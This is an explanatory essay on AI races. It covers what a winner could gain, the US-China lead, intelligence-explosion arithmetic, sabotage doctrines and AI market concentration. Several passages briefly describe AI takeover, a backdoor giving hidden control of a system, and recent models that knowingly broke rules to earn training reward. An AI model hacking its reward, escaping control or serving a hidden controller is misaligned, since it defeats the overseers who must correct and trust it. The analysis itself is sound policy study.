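# What the winner of an AI race could do: economic monopoly, prediction and control of people and states, and selfish or genocidal use

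## The claim about what the winner of an AI race would gain

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be the first to build much more capable artificial intelligence. Talk of such a race between the United States and China is now common in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to get to advanced AI first. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite both statements but argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

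The slogan leaves open what the winner would gain. Some writers say the winner could own most of the economy, predict and steer what people and governments do, and use that power selfishly or to destroy a group of people.

"Winner" here means the company, state or small group whose lead in AI is too large for the others to close in time. The small group might be a few company executives or government officials who control what the systems do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe the extreme case, in which one country, one company or even one person holds almost all global power. The type of winner matters because a company can beat every other company and still have to obey the state where its data centres are.

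### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does nearly all mental work at least as well as capable people, though definitions vary. Rendall and his two co-authors require it to match the most competent humans on most tasks. Those co-authors, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, earlier required a system much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), and they admit that others would call that superintelligence. Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

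Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one model, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Whoever owned such a system would own a workforce, which gives both economists and generals reason to care about it.

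An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that happens when AI does the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. The feedback loop could run through better software, better chips, or more capacity to mass-produce chips. In a race, an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one team is three months ahead when its AI takes over the research, and that research then goes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same threshold, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. Sceptics reply that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which more thinking can't speed up tenfold.

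The speed of the intelligence explosion also matters. Pimpale points out in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that Good's successors often imagined AI jumping from human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, which would leave the first project far ahead of the others. If the process takes months or years, as Pimpale expects from today's kind of AI, several projects may advance at a similar pace.

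Two more terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". Its holder might use it to create a *singleton*, a world order in which a single decision-maker at the top can put down any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

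### Where the claim came from

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) viewed singletons fairly favorably. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a machine. Bostrom thought that a good one could end arms races and solve other problems that separate states cannot solve between them, and that a singleton would more likely than not eventually form. He mentioned the claim about a winner only briefly, as one of the outcomes that a good singleton, set up in advance, might prevent. In that outcome, a state, an elite group or an individual gains a decisive technological lead, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to take enormous resources.

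He also explained why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. When a single state ruins itself, other states can overtake or invade it, some of its people can leave, and its neighbours' success gives reformers a model. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and he added that it might last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

Nine years later, in his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage". He was mainly worried about the machine itself, and argued that the fate of humans would depend on what a superintelligence did, as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Much of the later writing applies his term to a human who owns the machine. That use needs a separate argument, because a human owner has staff and rivals, is subject to laws and will eventually die.

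GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general AI, studied the AI race in 2017. For its first workshop, held on 29 May, it mapped possible futures that start with one company building AGI and depend on what that company does next. In *Avoiding the Precipice*, Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) expected the first mover's advantage to be decisive, because the first system's capabilities would grow exponentially and others would struggle to catch up. They assumed this exponential growth without arguing for it.

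The discussion at a second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October, was more careful. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership compared two paths in their write-up. On the winner-takes-all path, one actor holds a monopoly on AGI and is years ahead of everyone else. They gave Britain as a precedent. By 1900, with only 40 million people, it had used its lead in technology to build an empire of about a quarter of the Earth's land and population. On the co-evolving path, many actors advance at a similar level, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. They considered the race of 2017 a milder one, over narrow AI (systems good at one kind of task), and guessed that a winner-takes-all race might begin in about 15 years.

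Two of the questions they left open were how the winner would use its new power "to dominate existing structures" and whether it would have any reason to deal with those structures at all. The British case gives a partial answer, which is less absolute than "winner takes all" suggests. The British Empire covered a quarter of the world, and several industrial rivals remained outside it.

A year later, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sorted several dozen disaster scenarios by how powerful the AI is and whose agency causes the harm. One category is AI "aligned with malevolent humans", a universal weapon for whoever owns it. Another entry, "world-wide computer totalitarianism", is a global surveillance system that works as a world government, perhaps one that came to power by promising to prevent other dangers.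 This would not require superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. They suggest that the secret service of a nuclear power, which already has armies and money, might need only narrow AI to play geopolitics like a board game or mine the data of a whole society.

The catalogue shows little more than that people had thought of these dangers. Turchin and Denkenberger leave the relative probabilities to future work. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so a winner who only took everyone else's wealth would not count. Their guess about the size of the lead also gives some reason to doubt that there would be a winner. They assume about 100 teams whose dates of success are spread evenly over two years, which puts about seven days between one team and the next. They think this may be too short to gain a decisive advantage.

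Since then, a slower version of the claim has appeared. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) compares a sudden seizure of power to the Spanish conquest in the Americas, but it also describes a gradual one, in which machines do more and more of the work, people can no longer trade labour for income, and those who own the AI systems and other capital control the future. This could happen without anyone planning it, and there may be no moment when anyone notices it happening.

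### The five premises

Put together, the argument has five premises.

1. One company, state or small group gets a lead in AI that lasts, because the others cannot close it in time.
2. The lead becomes an economic monopoly, first over AI itself and then over much of what AI can produce.
3. The lead becomes predictive power: the winner can forecast what a person, a group or a government will do better than others can, and can act on the forecast.
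4. The winner uses this power selfishly, to enrich or entrench itself at everyone else's cost, or uses it to destroy a group of people.
5. Nobody can stop the winner, whether rival states, its own government, its staff or the public.

Economic monopoly and predictive power would both come from the lead in AI, but either could exist without the other. A firm could sell nearly all the world's AI and be no better than anyone else at foreseeing a coup. A police state could closely predict and steer its citizens' behaviour with only a modest share of the world economy. The two would probably reinforce each other, since money buys data and computing power, and foresight helps make money in markets. But the argument needs only one of them, so refuting the monopoly premise would not refute the rest. This matters because today's economy is far from such a monopoly. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*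 reports that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

The fourth premise concerns motive, which no fact about technology can establish. Bostrom distinguished having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale wants to merge the two, arguing that an advantage its holder would never use hardly counts as one, but his own historical example is a reason to keep them separate. In the early Cold War, only the United States had atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union before the chance passed. Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill. For some years the United States had the ability but was unwilling to use it, which a test that merged the two would miss.

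Whether anyone could stop the winner depends on nearly every earlier step in the argument. The winner could defeat opponents with wealth, foresight or weapons, though weapons usually get little attention when the argument is made. Amodei puts swarms of autonomous drones first on his list of tools for seizing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, a 2025 paper, describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which the first state to reach superintelligence could halt every other AI programme by threat or by force. The earlier steps also depend on whether the leader can be stopped, because there is no lasting lead if rivals can sabotage the leader's data centres early on.

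So the full conclusion requires four steps in sequence: a lasting lead, monopoly or predictive power or both, bad use, and the failure of all resistance. Conclusions that depend on several steps are less likely than they seem. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, given the steps before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 6 per cent, rising to about 41 per cent if each step had an 80 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion's probability depends on whether one judges each step likely or nearly certain.

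Amodei observes that even if several powers had equally good AI and none could overpower the others, each could still use it to repress its own population, and the world might divide into autocratic blocs. To do this, a government needs a lead only over its own citizens. The premise that AI would let a government predict its own citizens' behavior is therefore the one that depends least on anyone winning a race. It is also the premise on which present-day governments provide the most evidence.

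Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026) describes a similar scheme in three parts: AI lets a few actors acquire power, they use it to disempower the majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. One difference is that the fourth premise also covers a winner who destroyed a minority and left the majority in comfort, which their definition would not.

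### Whom the AI obeys

In the argument about a winner, the AI does what it is told, and the danger comes from whoever gives it instructions. This differs from the best-known fear about superintelligence, which is that it would escape all human control and pursue aims of its own.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish most clearly between the dangers of misaligned and aligned AGI. They call an AI *aligned*, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Misaligned AGI could cause what they call a takeover catastrophe, in which the AI disempowers humanity, while aligned AGI could cause a misuse catastrophe, in which some humans use it to dominate the rest. A misuse catastrophe requires a fair degree of alignment, because nobody can build a dictatorship on a system that will not reliably follow the dictator's orders.

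Research that makes AI more obedient lowers the risk of takeover but may raise the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly do both. They think this trade-off varies with the technique and the social setting, and that some methods could reduce one risk without increasing the other.

Heads of AI companies accept the distinction too. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a country of 50 million geniuses suddenly appeared, and he lists the geniuses' own intentions separately from the possibility that a dictator or a rogue company controls them. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among possible culprits, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, which he admits is awkward to say as the head of one. The World Peace Foundation's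 *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose list of fears begins with "a bad guy" who gets superintelligence first. He also names China. Both men run companies in the race and place the worst danger abroad, which doesn't make them wrong. Bostrom's original version was broader and included any state, elite group or individual with the lead.

The two dangers can overlap. A competitor that cuts corners on safety to get ahead may win the race and then find that its AI does not obey it. In that case, as Rendall and colleagues put it, the AI might itself become the "hierarch". In an intermediate case, the AI would be perfectly obedient, but to someone other than the official winner of the race. An engineer or an intruder could bring this about by planting a backdoor, a hidden route of control, in a system that seems to serve a government or a company.

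## Whether an AI race can have a winner

Measurable leads in AI today are a few months long. The first premise holds only if something turns those months into a lead that rivals cannot close in time.

The usual explanation of how an AI race could produce a winner is an intelligence explosion that begins with the leader. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the belief that the leader's advantage can only grow from then on. On this view, shortages of chips or power would slow the leader only for a while, because its AI would design better chips and speed up their production. The paper quotes a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those years are nearly over, so a first test of the prediction is possible.

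### What a six-month lead can become

If one developer is six months ahead of another and both work at the same pace, which never changes, the leader will always be ahead by six months of work at that pace.

Now suppose that AI takes over the research once it reaches some threshold of ability, and that this doubles a developer's pace. The leader crosses the threshold first and moves at double speed for six months while the follower continues at the original pace. The gap grows from six months of progress to twelve, then stops growing when the follower crosses too.

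Things go differently if the pace keeps doubling, once at the threshold and again every six months after it.

| Months since the leader crossed | Gap at a constant pace | Gap if the pace doubles once | Gap if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 18 | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| 24 | 6 | 12 | 96 |

After two years of repeated doubling, the leader is ahead by eight years of work at the original pace. But the follower still reaches every milestone six months after the leader. The lead is therefore decisive only if the leader uses one of those six-month windows to stop the follower from ever reaching the milestone, for instance by disabling its data centres or cornering the supply of chips.

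All this assumes that both developers speed up equally. A follower with far fewer chips would probably speed up less and fall further behind in time as well, while one that could copy the leader's work would catch up. Chips and copying may therefore matter more than the size of the lead when the race speeds up.

### How many developers are in the running

Turchin and Denkenberger calculated that 100 teams spread over two years would be seven days apart. They doubted that a seven-day lead would be enough, because a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself. They also expected rivalry to shrink the lead, since a developer who sees a competitor launch will launch too, even if its own AI isn't ready. Several AIs would then take off at once. They might share the world peacefully, or they might fight until only one AI or a small group was left, so there could still be a winner.

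The numbers used in this estimate were guesses. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite did count 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, but few could afford to compete now. According to *Our latest work* (2026), a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

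Turchin and Denkenberger counted only about ten main players. If ten developers succeeded at evenly spaced times over the same two years, they would be 73 days apart, and five would be nearly five months apart. Real intervals would be uneven. If each developer's date of success fell at random within the two years, the chance that the first would lead the second by more than six months would be almost zero with 100 developers, about 6 per cent with ten and about 24 per cent with five. Copying would shorten the gaps between developers, and secrecy would lengthen them. A long lead is much more plausible in a small field, though still not the most likely result.

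### Has the speed-up begun?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own development in at least one company. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November 2026. Its main estimate, reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have been improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the true figure could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80 per cent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

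That looks like the table's single doubling. It matters more whether further doublings will follow, and METR reported no significant bottleneck that would prevent them. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure. One reason for caution is that staff who used the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI, while the company's measured progress had only about doubled. Either the staff overestimate their productivity or a large increase in work produces only a small increase in progress.

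A second METR report, from 20 November, covered the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, that length has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Naam disputes that such trends carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than a benchmark. The length of task that OpenAI's systems finish 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's chart would predict if extrapolated. Epoch AI had already suggested a reason. It found that progress sped up with the first reasoning models in 2024, most clearly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and a developer can train on the result. Work that is harder to check may not have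 sped up as much. METR's figure for Anthropic also comes from benchmark scores, so it has the same weakness. Much of AI research is hard to check, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

The speed-up also hasn't obviously favoured one company. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, and if it sped up when Anthropic did, neither gained on the other.

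### The gap between the United States and China

American developers' lead over Chinese ones is longer and easier to document. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, American companies have made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026. The prediction in Anthropic's old pitch has not come true so far, at least for publicly released models.

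According to MeriTalk, Stanford's AI Index found an even smaller gap. The top American model was 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026, and the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The 2.7 per cent figure comes from a ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer. Epoch AI's index is the better guide here, because a model can win votes without being able to do a day's research unsupervised.

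The United States' seven-month lead is shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The United States uses roughly 16 times as much computing power for training, which on its own would imply a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

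The hardware gap between the United States and China is very large. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* puts Horinger's capacity at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on one of Nvidia's chips. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 25 times that capacity in the chips known as TPUs alone. China has the electricity it needs but lacks the chips, and Epoch AI does not expect the gap to close this decade.

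Chip production gives the same picture as the comparison of individual data centres, which alone could mislead because a country might have many middling ones. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Multiplied together, these figures put Huawei's output of computing power at about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's in 2026 and about a hundredth in 2028.

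A government could give away much of this lead by exporting chips. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would supply more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. The United States has already allowed some H200 exports under conditions. A longer race may also favor China. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts a fast intelligence explosion led by the United States, concedes that China would be in a strong position if the explosion didn't come until the 2030s, when China's energy advantage and growing chip industry would matter more.

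### Models that nobody outside has seen

The lags of four and seven months compare publicly released models, but the leading companies have better ones. METR found that three internal Anthropic models, whose training ended between July and October 2026, outperform any public model. On 24 November, Axios reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the speed-up at Anthropic is clear only when the chart includes these internal models.

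If a Chinese lab releases its models promptly and an American one waits four months, a lag of seven months between their public models means a real lag of about eleven. Withholding a model also protects the lead, because a rival needs to query a model to distil it. Selective release therefore makes a company's lead longer and harder for others to judge, whatever the company's reasons.

A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 gives some idea of what such models can do. The companies said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

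A secret way to break other people's encryption would be a real strategic advantage, and a clear winner would have been the only one to have it. In this case, two rivals had each found weaknesses, which makes it unlikely that either was far ahead of the other. This doesn't prove that they were tied, because they may have found different weaknesses, or the same one several months apart, and the worked example assumes a lead of only several months.

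The episode is less reassuring for other countries. Both companies are American and took their findings to the US government, which may for a time have known about weaknesses that its rivals had not found. The companies say these weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both have brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027, and the US government's advantage will mostly disappear as others follow. On the evidence of late 2026, it makes more sense to speak of a leading country than of a leading company.

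### Copying and slow adoption

Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who steals them gets the result of years of research at once.

But a rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a nation's power will depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. A rival with the leader's best model and a tenth of its chips could run about a tenth as many automated researchers, and would immediately start to fall behind again. Poorer developers face a gap of that size. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

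Anthropic says that Chinese labs have stayed close only through talent, loopholes in American export controls and large-scale distillation attacks. It is arguing for tighter controls on its competitors, and China's embassy has called similar accusations against one lab, Moonshot, entirely unfounded. If Anthropic is right, the present lag is short in large part because enforcement is weak, and the Institute for Progress's figure of 13 months is closer to the lead a determined leader could have.

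Slow adoption, which the sceptics attribute to procurement and production, is a good reason to doubt that a lead in AI would quickly become a lead in everything else, including economic growth. It is a weaker reason to doubt the lead itself, because the developer does the research that widens it in its own data centres. Cyberweapons are also software, so making them doesn't require a factory.

### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

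Even a vast lead in AI might not let one nuclear power dictate to another. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most respects, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear deterrent would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome that deterrent too. To make this possible, AI might have to find every submarine, locate every mobile launcher, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines*, imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

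The political scientist James Fearon doubts it. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his argument, countermeasures could defeat such schemes, and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. AI might also help states to hide and protect their weapons. The standard reply is that we can't judge, just as gorillas could not have worked out how humans would defeat them. That reply has some force, but it gives no reason to think any particular scheme would work. A government planning a disarming strike would also need to be nearly certain about every warhead, because a few surviving missiles could destroy its largest cities. For that certainty it would be relying on a system that nobody had tried in a war.

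If Fearon is right, deterrence rules out the complete world domination in Bostrom's definition but not subnuclear dominance. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a winner that had to leave a few nuclear powers alone could still dominate the rest.

Rivals might also act before the lead became decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the model of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival bidding for dominance would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps first with covert attacks that spoiled its training runs and, as a last resort, by striking its data centres. They think sabotage is easy enough that the AI powers are already in this position. They want states to make the balance more stable by agreeing in advance how such a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what goes on inside. As a precedent,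 the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

Rendall and his co-authors reply, roughly, that an attack on a rival was considered in the past but not carried out. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed state over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

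The whole scheme depends on that "evidently", and a rival's progress is hard to see from outside. Analysts can count missiles in satellite photographs, and Epoch AI can estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, but neither method reveals what a model can do. METR needed 11 weeks of access, with the company's cooperation, to conclude that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. A foreign government would have to guess, so it might miss the moment to act or attack a project that was never going to win. Sabotage makes an unchallenged victory less likely without reliably preventing one, and it makes war more likely.

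### A race without a human winner

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that no human wins the race if the first superintelligence obeys nobody, and that racing makes this outcome more likely.

They argue that building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely, so racing rewards the developers who take the most risk, who may well arrive first. Racing also uses up the time for safety research, makes it harder for the Americans and the Chinese to share what they learn, and encourages secrecy. Developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one sets the level of risk for everybody. Fear of losing makes this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who thought defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control, just as some people during the Cold War preferred nuclear war to a communist victory.

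How likely AI is to escape control is an open question, as the three authors acknowledge. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also point to recent systems that, to earn a reward in training, knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them.

Aschenbrenner draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger, arguing that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment, whereas in a close race nobody can slow down without falling behind. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would let the United States get that far ahead and that a government that had won the lead would choose to use it for safety.

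In the worked example, after two years of repeated doubling, the leader is ahead by what would have been eight years of progress at the old pace. The follower is still only six months behind in time, so it would catch up if the leader stopped for six months to check whether its system can be trusted.

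## Monopoly of the market for AI

A company that leads in AI can charge monopoly prices only if its customers cannot get something nearly as good elsewhere. For summarising reports, for example, an open-weight model a few months behind the best closed one may be good enough, in which case the price of using it limits what the leader can charge for that work.

A monopoly is a market with one seller, and an oligopoly is a market with a few. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could, usually because the business has a large cost that doesn't grow with sales. Water supply is a standard example, since a second set of pipes under the same street would cost as much as the first and deliver no more water. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward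 natural monopoly, because training a model is expensive and each answer it gives is cheap.

### Paying for the same model twice

Suppose training a model costs $10 billion and each unit of service costs $1 to supply. A single firm that sells 10 billion units spends $20 billion, or $2 per unit. If two firms each train a model and split the sales, each spends $15 billion to supply 5 billion units, or $3 per unit. The extra dollar pays for a second model that does the same work as the first. Vipra and Korinek accept that a single producer would be the most efficient for this reason, but it would also have power over prices, so it could charge more than $2.

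The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, total sales are always 10 billion units.

| Assumption | Cost per unit, one firm | Cost per unit, two firms with half each |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 | $3 |
| Each unit costs $5 to supply | $6 | $7 |
| The model needs replacing halfway through | $3 | $5 |
| The second firm imitates the first for $0.5 billion | $2 | $3 for the leader, $1.10 for the imitator |

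When each unit costs $5 to supply, having two firms raises the cost by only 17 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original example. This matters because AI is no longer cheap to supply. Accounts that Anthropic published this autumn to prepare for a stock-market listing show that its spending on computing and infrastructure rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 per cent, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). This implies a total of nearly $19 billion, more than half of its revenue. Some of this must have gone on training, but demand also exceeded the company's capacity, and it had to buy $5 billion of computing at short notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A firm without enough chips to meet demand cannot take over the whole market, however good its model is.

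The example also assumes that the two models are interchangeable. If some customers prefer one model and some prefer the other, both firms can charge enough to cover their training costs. The economist Noah Smith points out in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that Anthropic focused on selling to businesses while OpenAI built a brand with consumers.

Imitation does more damage to the leader. An imitator with costs of $1.10 can undercut a leader that must charge $3 to get its money back. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek thought this threat was limited, citing research in which small models trained on ChatGPT's answers matched it on general questions but lacked its breadth and depth. Since then, this kind of training, called distillation, has helped Chinese labs stay within months of American ones.

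Frequently replacing AI models raises the total cost of training, which favours a single firm, but it also gives rivals a new chance to overtake the leader every few months. Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding.

### How a price war can end in monopoly

Vipra and Korinek's first paper described a market in which OpenAI had most of the sales and its model, GPT-4, was well ahead. About a year later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) found "fierce competition" among the leading developers. OpenAI had cut the cost per unit of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, and many observers thought that the leading labs' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

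In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms with identical products undercut one another until the price equals the cost of supplying one more unit. In the example, that price is $1, so each firm loses the entire $10 billion it spent on training. Investors will fund such losses only while they expect profits later.

A price war is weak evidence against a future monopoly. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the online platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those markets went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before most companies failed, leaving one or a few that could charge monopoly prices. They call this market tipping. AI lacks one cause of tipping, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join, whereas a social network is useless without them. But AI also has high fixed costs, and its users also tend to stay with the product they know.

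The number of firms that can survive depends on how training costs compare with sales. If the price in the example settled at $4, each unit would contribute $3 towards training, and 10 billion units would bring in $30 billion, enough for three firms. If training costs then tripled, only one firm could survive unless sales tripled too. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, spending on computing for the best models had roughly tripled every year for 15 years, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

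Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on computing and infrastructure was a little over four times as high. If revenue were growing faster than spending across the whole industry, the market could support more firms than before. But Anthropic probably took some of its new sales from rivals, and its largest bills are still to come.

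The number of competitors could also fall if firms expect the winner to take everything. Economists model this as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays to compete but only one gets the prize. If a team puts in effort *x* and its rival puts in *y*, the team's chance of winning is *ax* / (*b* + *x* + *y*), where *a* is the best chance its technology allows and *b* measures the difficulty of the problem. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of effort costs *c*, the team breaks even when the two teams' combined effort is *a*/*c* − *b*, and should expect to lose money when it is higher.

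Let *a* be 0.8 and *b* be 1 for both teams, and let effort cost the stronger team 0.10 per unit and the weaker team 0.16. Their limits are 7 and 4. If the stronger team cares only about winning and spends until it breaks even, it puts in 7 units. The weaker team would lose money on any effort, so it stays out. With more teams, only the one with the highest limit enters, or several if they tie. Adding a smaller prize for partial success raises the limits, and so the spending, but doesn't change this rule.

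The weaker team stays out only because the stronger one is willing to give up its profit. If the stronger team tried to maximise profit, it would spend about 1.8 units if it had no competitor, well below the weaker team's limit. The weaker team would then enter, and the two would spend about 1.9 and 2.1 units. The weaker team would have a slightly better chance of winning, 34 per cent against 30. An AI company that believes the prize is the whole economy may well spend like the team that cares only about winning, and will be hard to compete with for as long as its investors agree.

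### Prices and market shares in 2026

Anthropic earned $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that it made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blamed the high price of short-term computing. Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but this was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes and is a poor measure of how the business is doing.

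These are not monopoly profits. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Nolan thinks these reductions may reflect price cuts by competitors. The lost revenue was only about 3.5 per cent of the quarter's total, so this price competition looks much milder than the price war of 2023 and 2024.

The leading seller has probably changed as well, despite its large share in 2023. At the end of that year, OpenAI received 39 per cent of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, received another 30 per cent. Google had 7 per cent, and Anthropic was too small to list separately. By April 2026, Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue or was about to, according to a report that Smith cites.

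Jason Furman, President Obama's former chief economist, has written that the leading edge of AI has become "fiercely competitive" instead of consolidating as so many other industries have. Smith held a similar view in December 2025, when he wondered whether AI would turn out like solar power or airlines, vitally important but not very profitable. By April he was more worried, because customers were paying a great deal for AI agents that write software, nearly all the money was going to Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta and xAI seemed unable to keep up. He still thought Google and the Chinese labs might catch up if progress slowed.

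Furman and Smith can both be right, because several companies can have models of similar quality while two of them collect most of the revenue. Korinek and Vipra saw something like this in 2024, when the best models were close substitutes but OpenAI was far ahead in users and revenue.

Two sellers are better for customers than one, though not always by much. In 2023 Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for the AI assistant in its office software, and Google planned to charge the same for its own assistant. Vipra and Korinek saw this as a possible sign of a duopoly. Two firms can keep their prices the same without conspiring, since each can see the other's price and knows that a cut would be matched. A duopoly would still not be the monopoly that the argument about a winner requires, because either firm could gain customers by undercutting the other.

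### Chips, capital and the next bust

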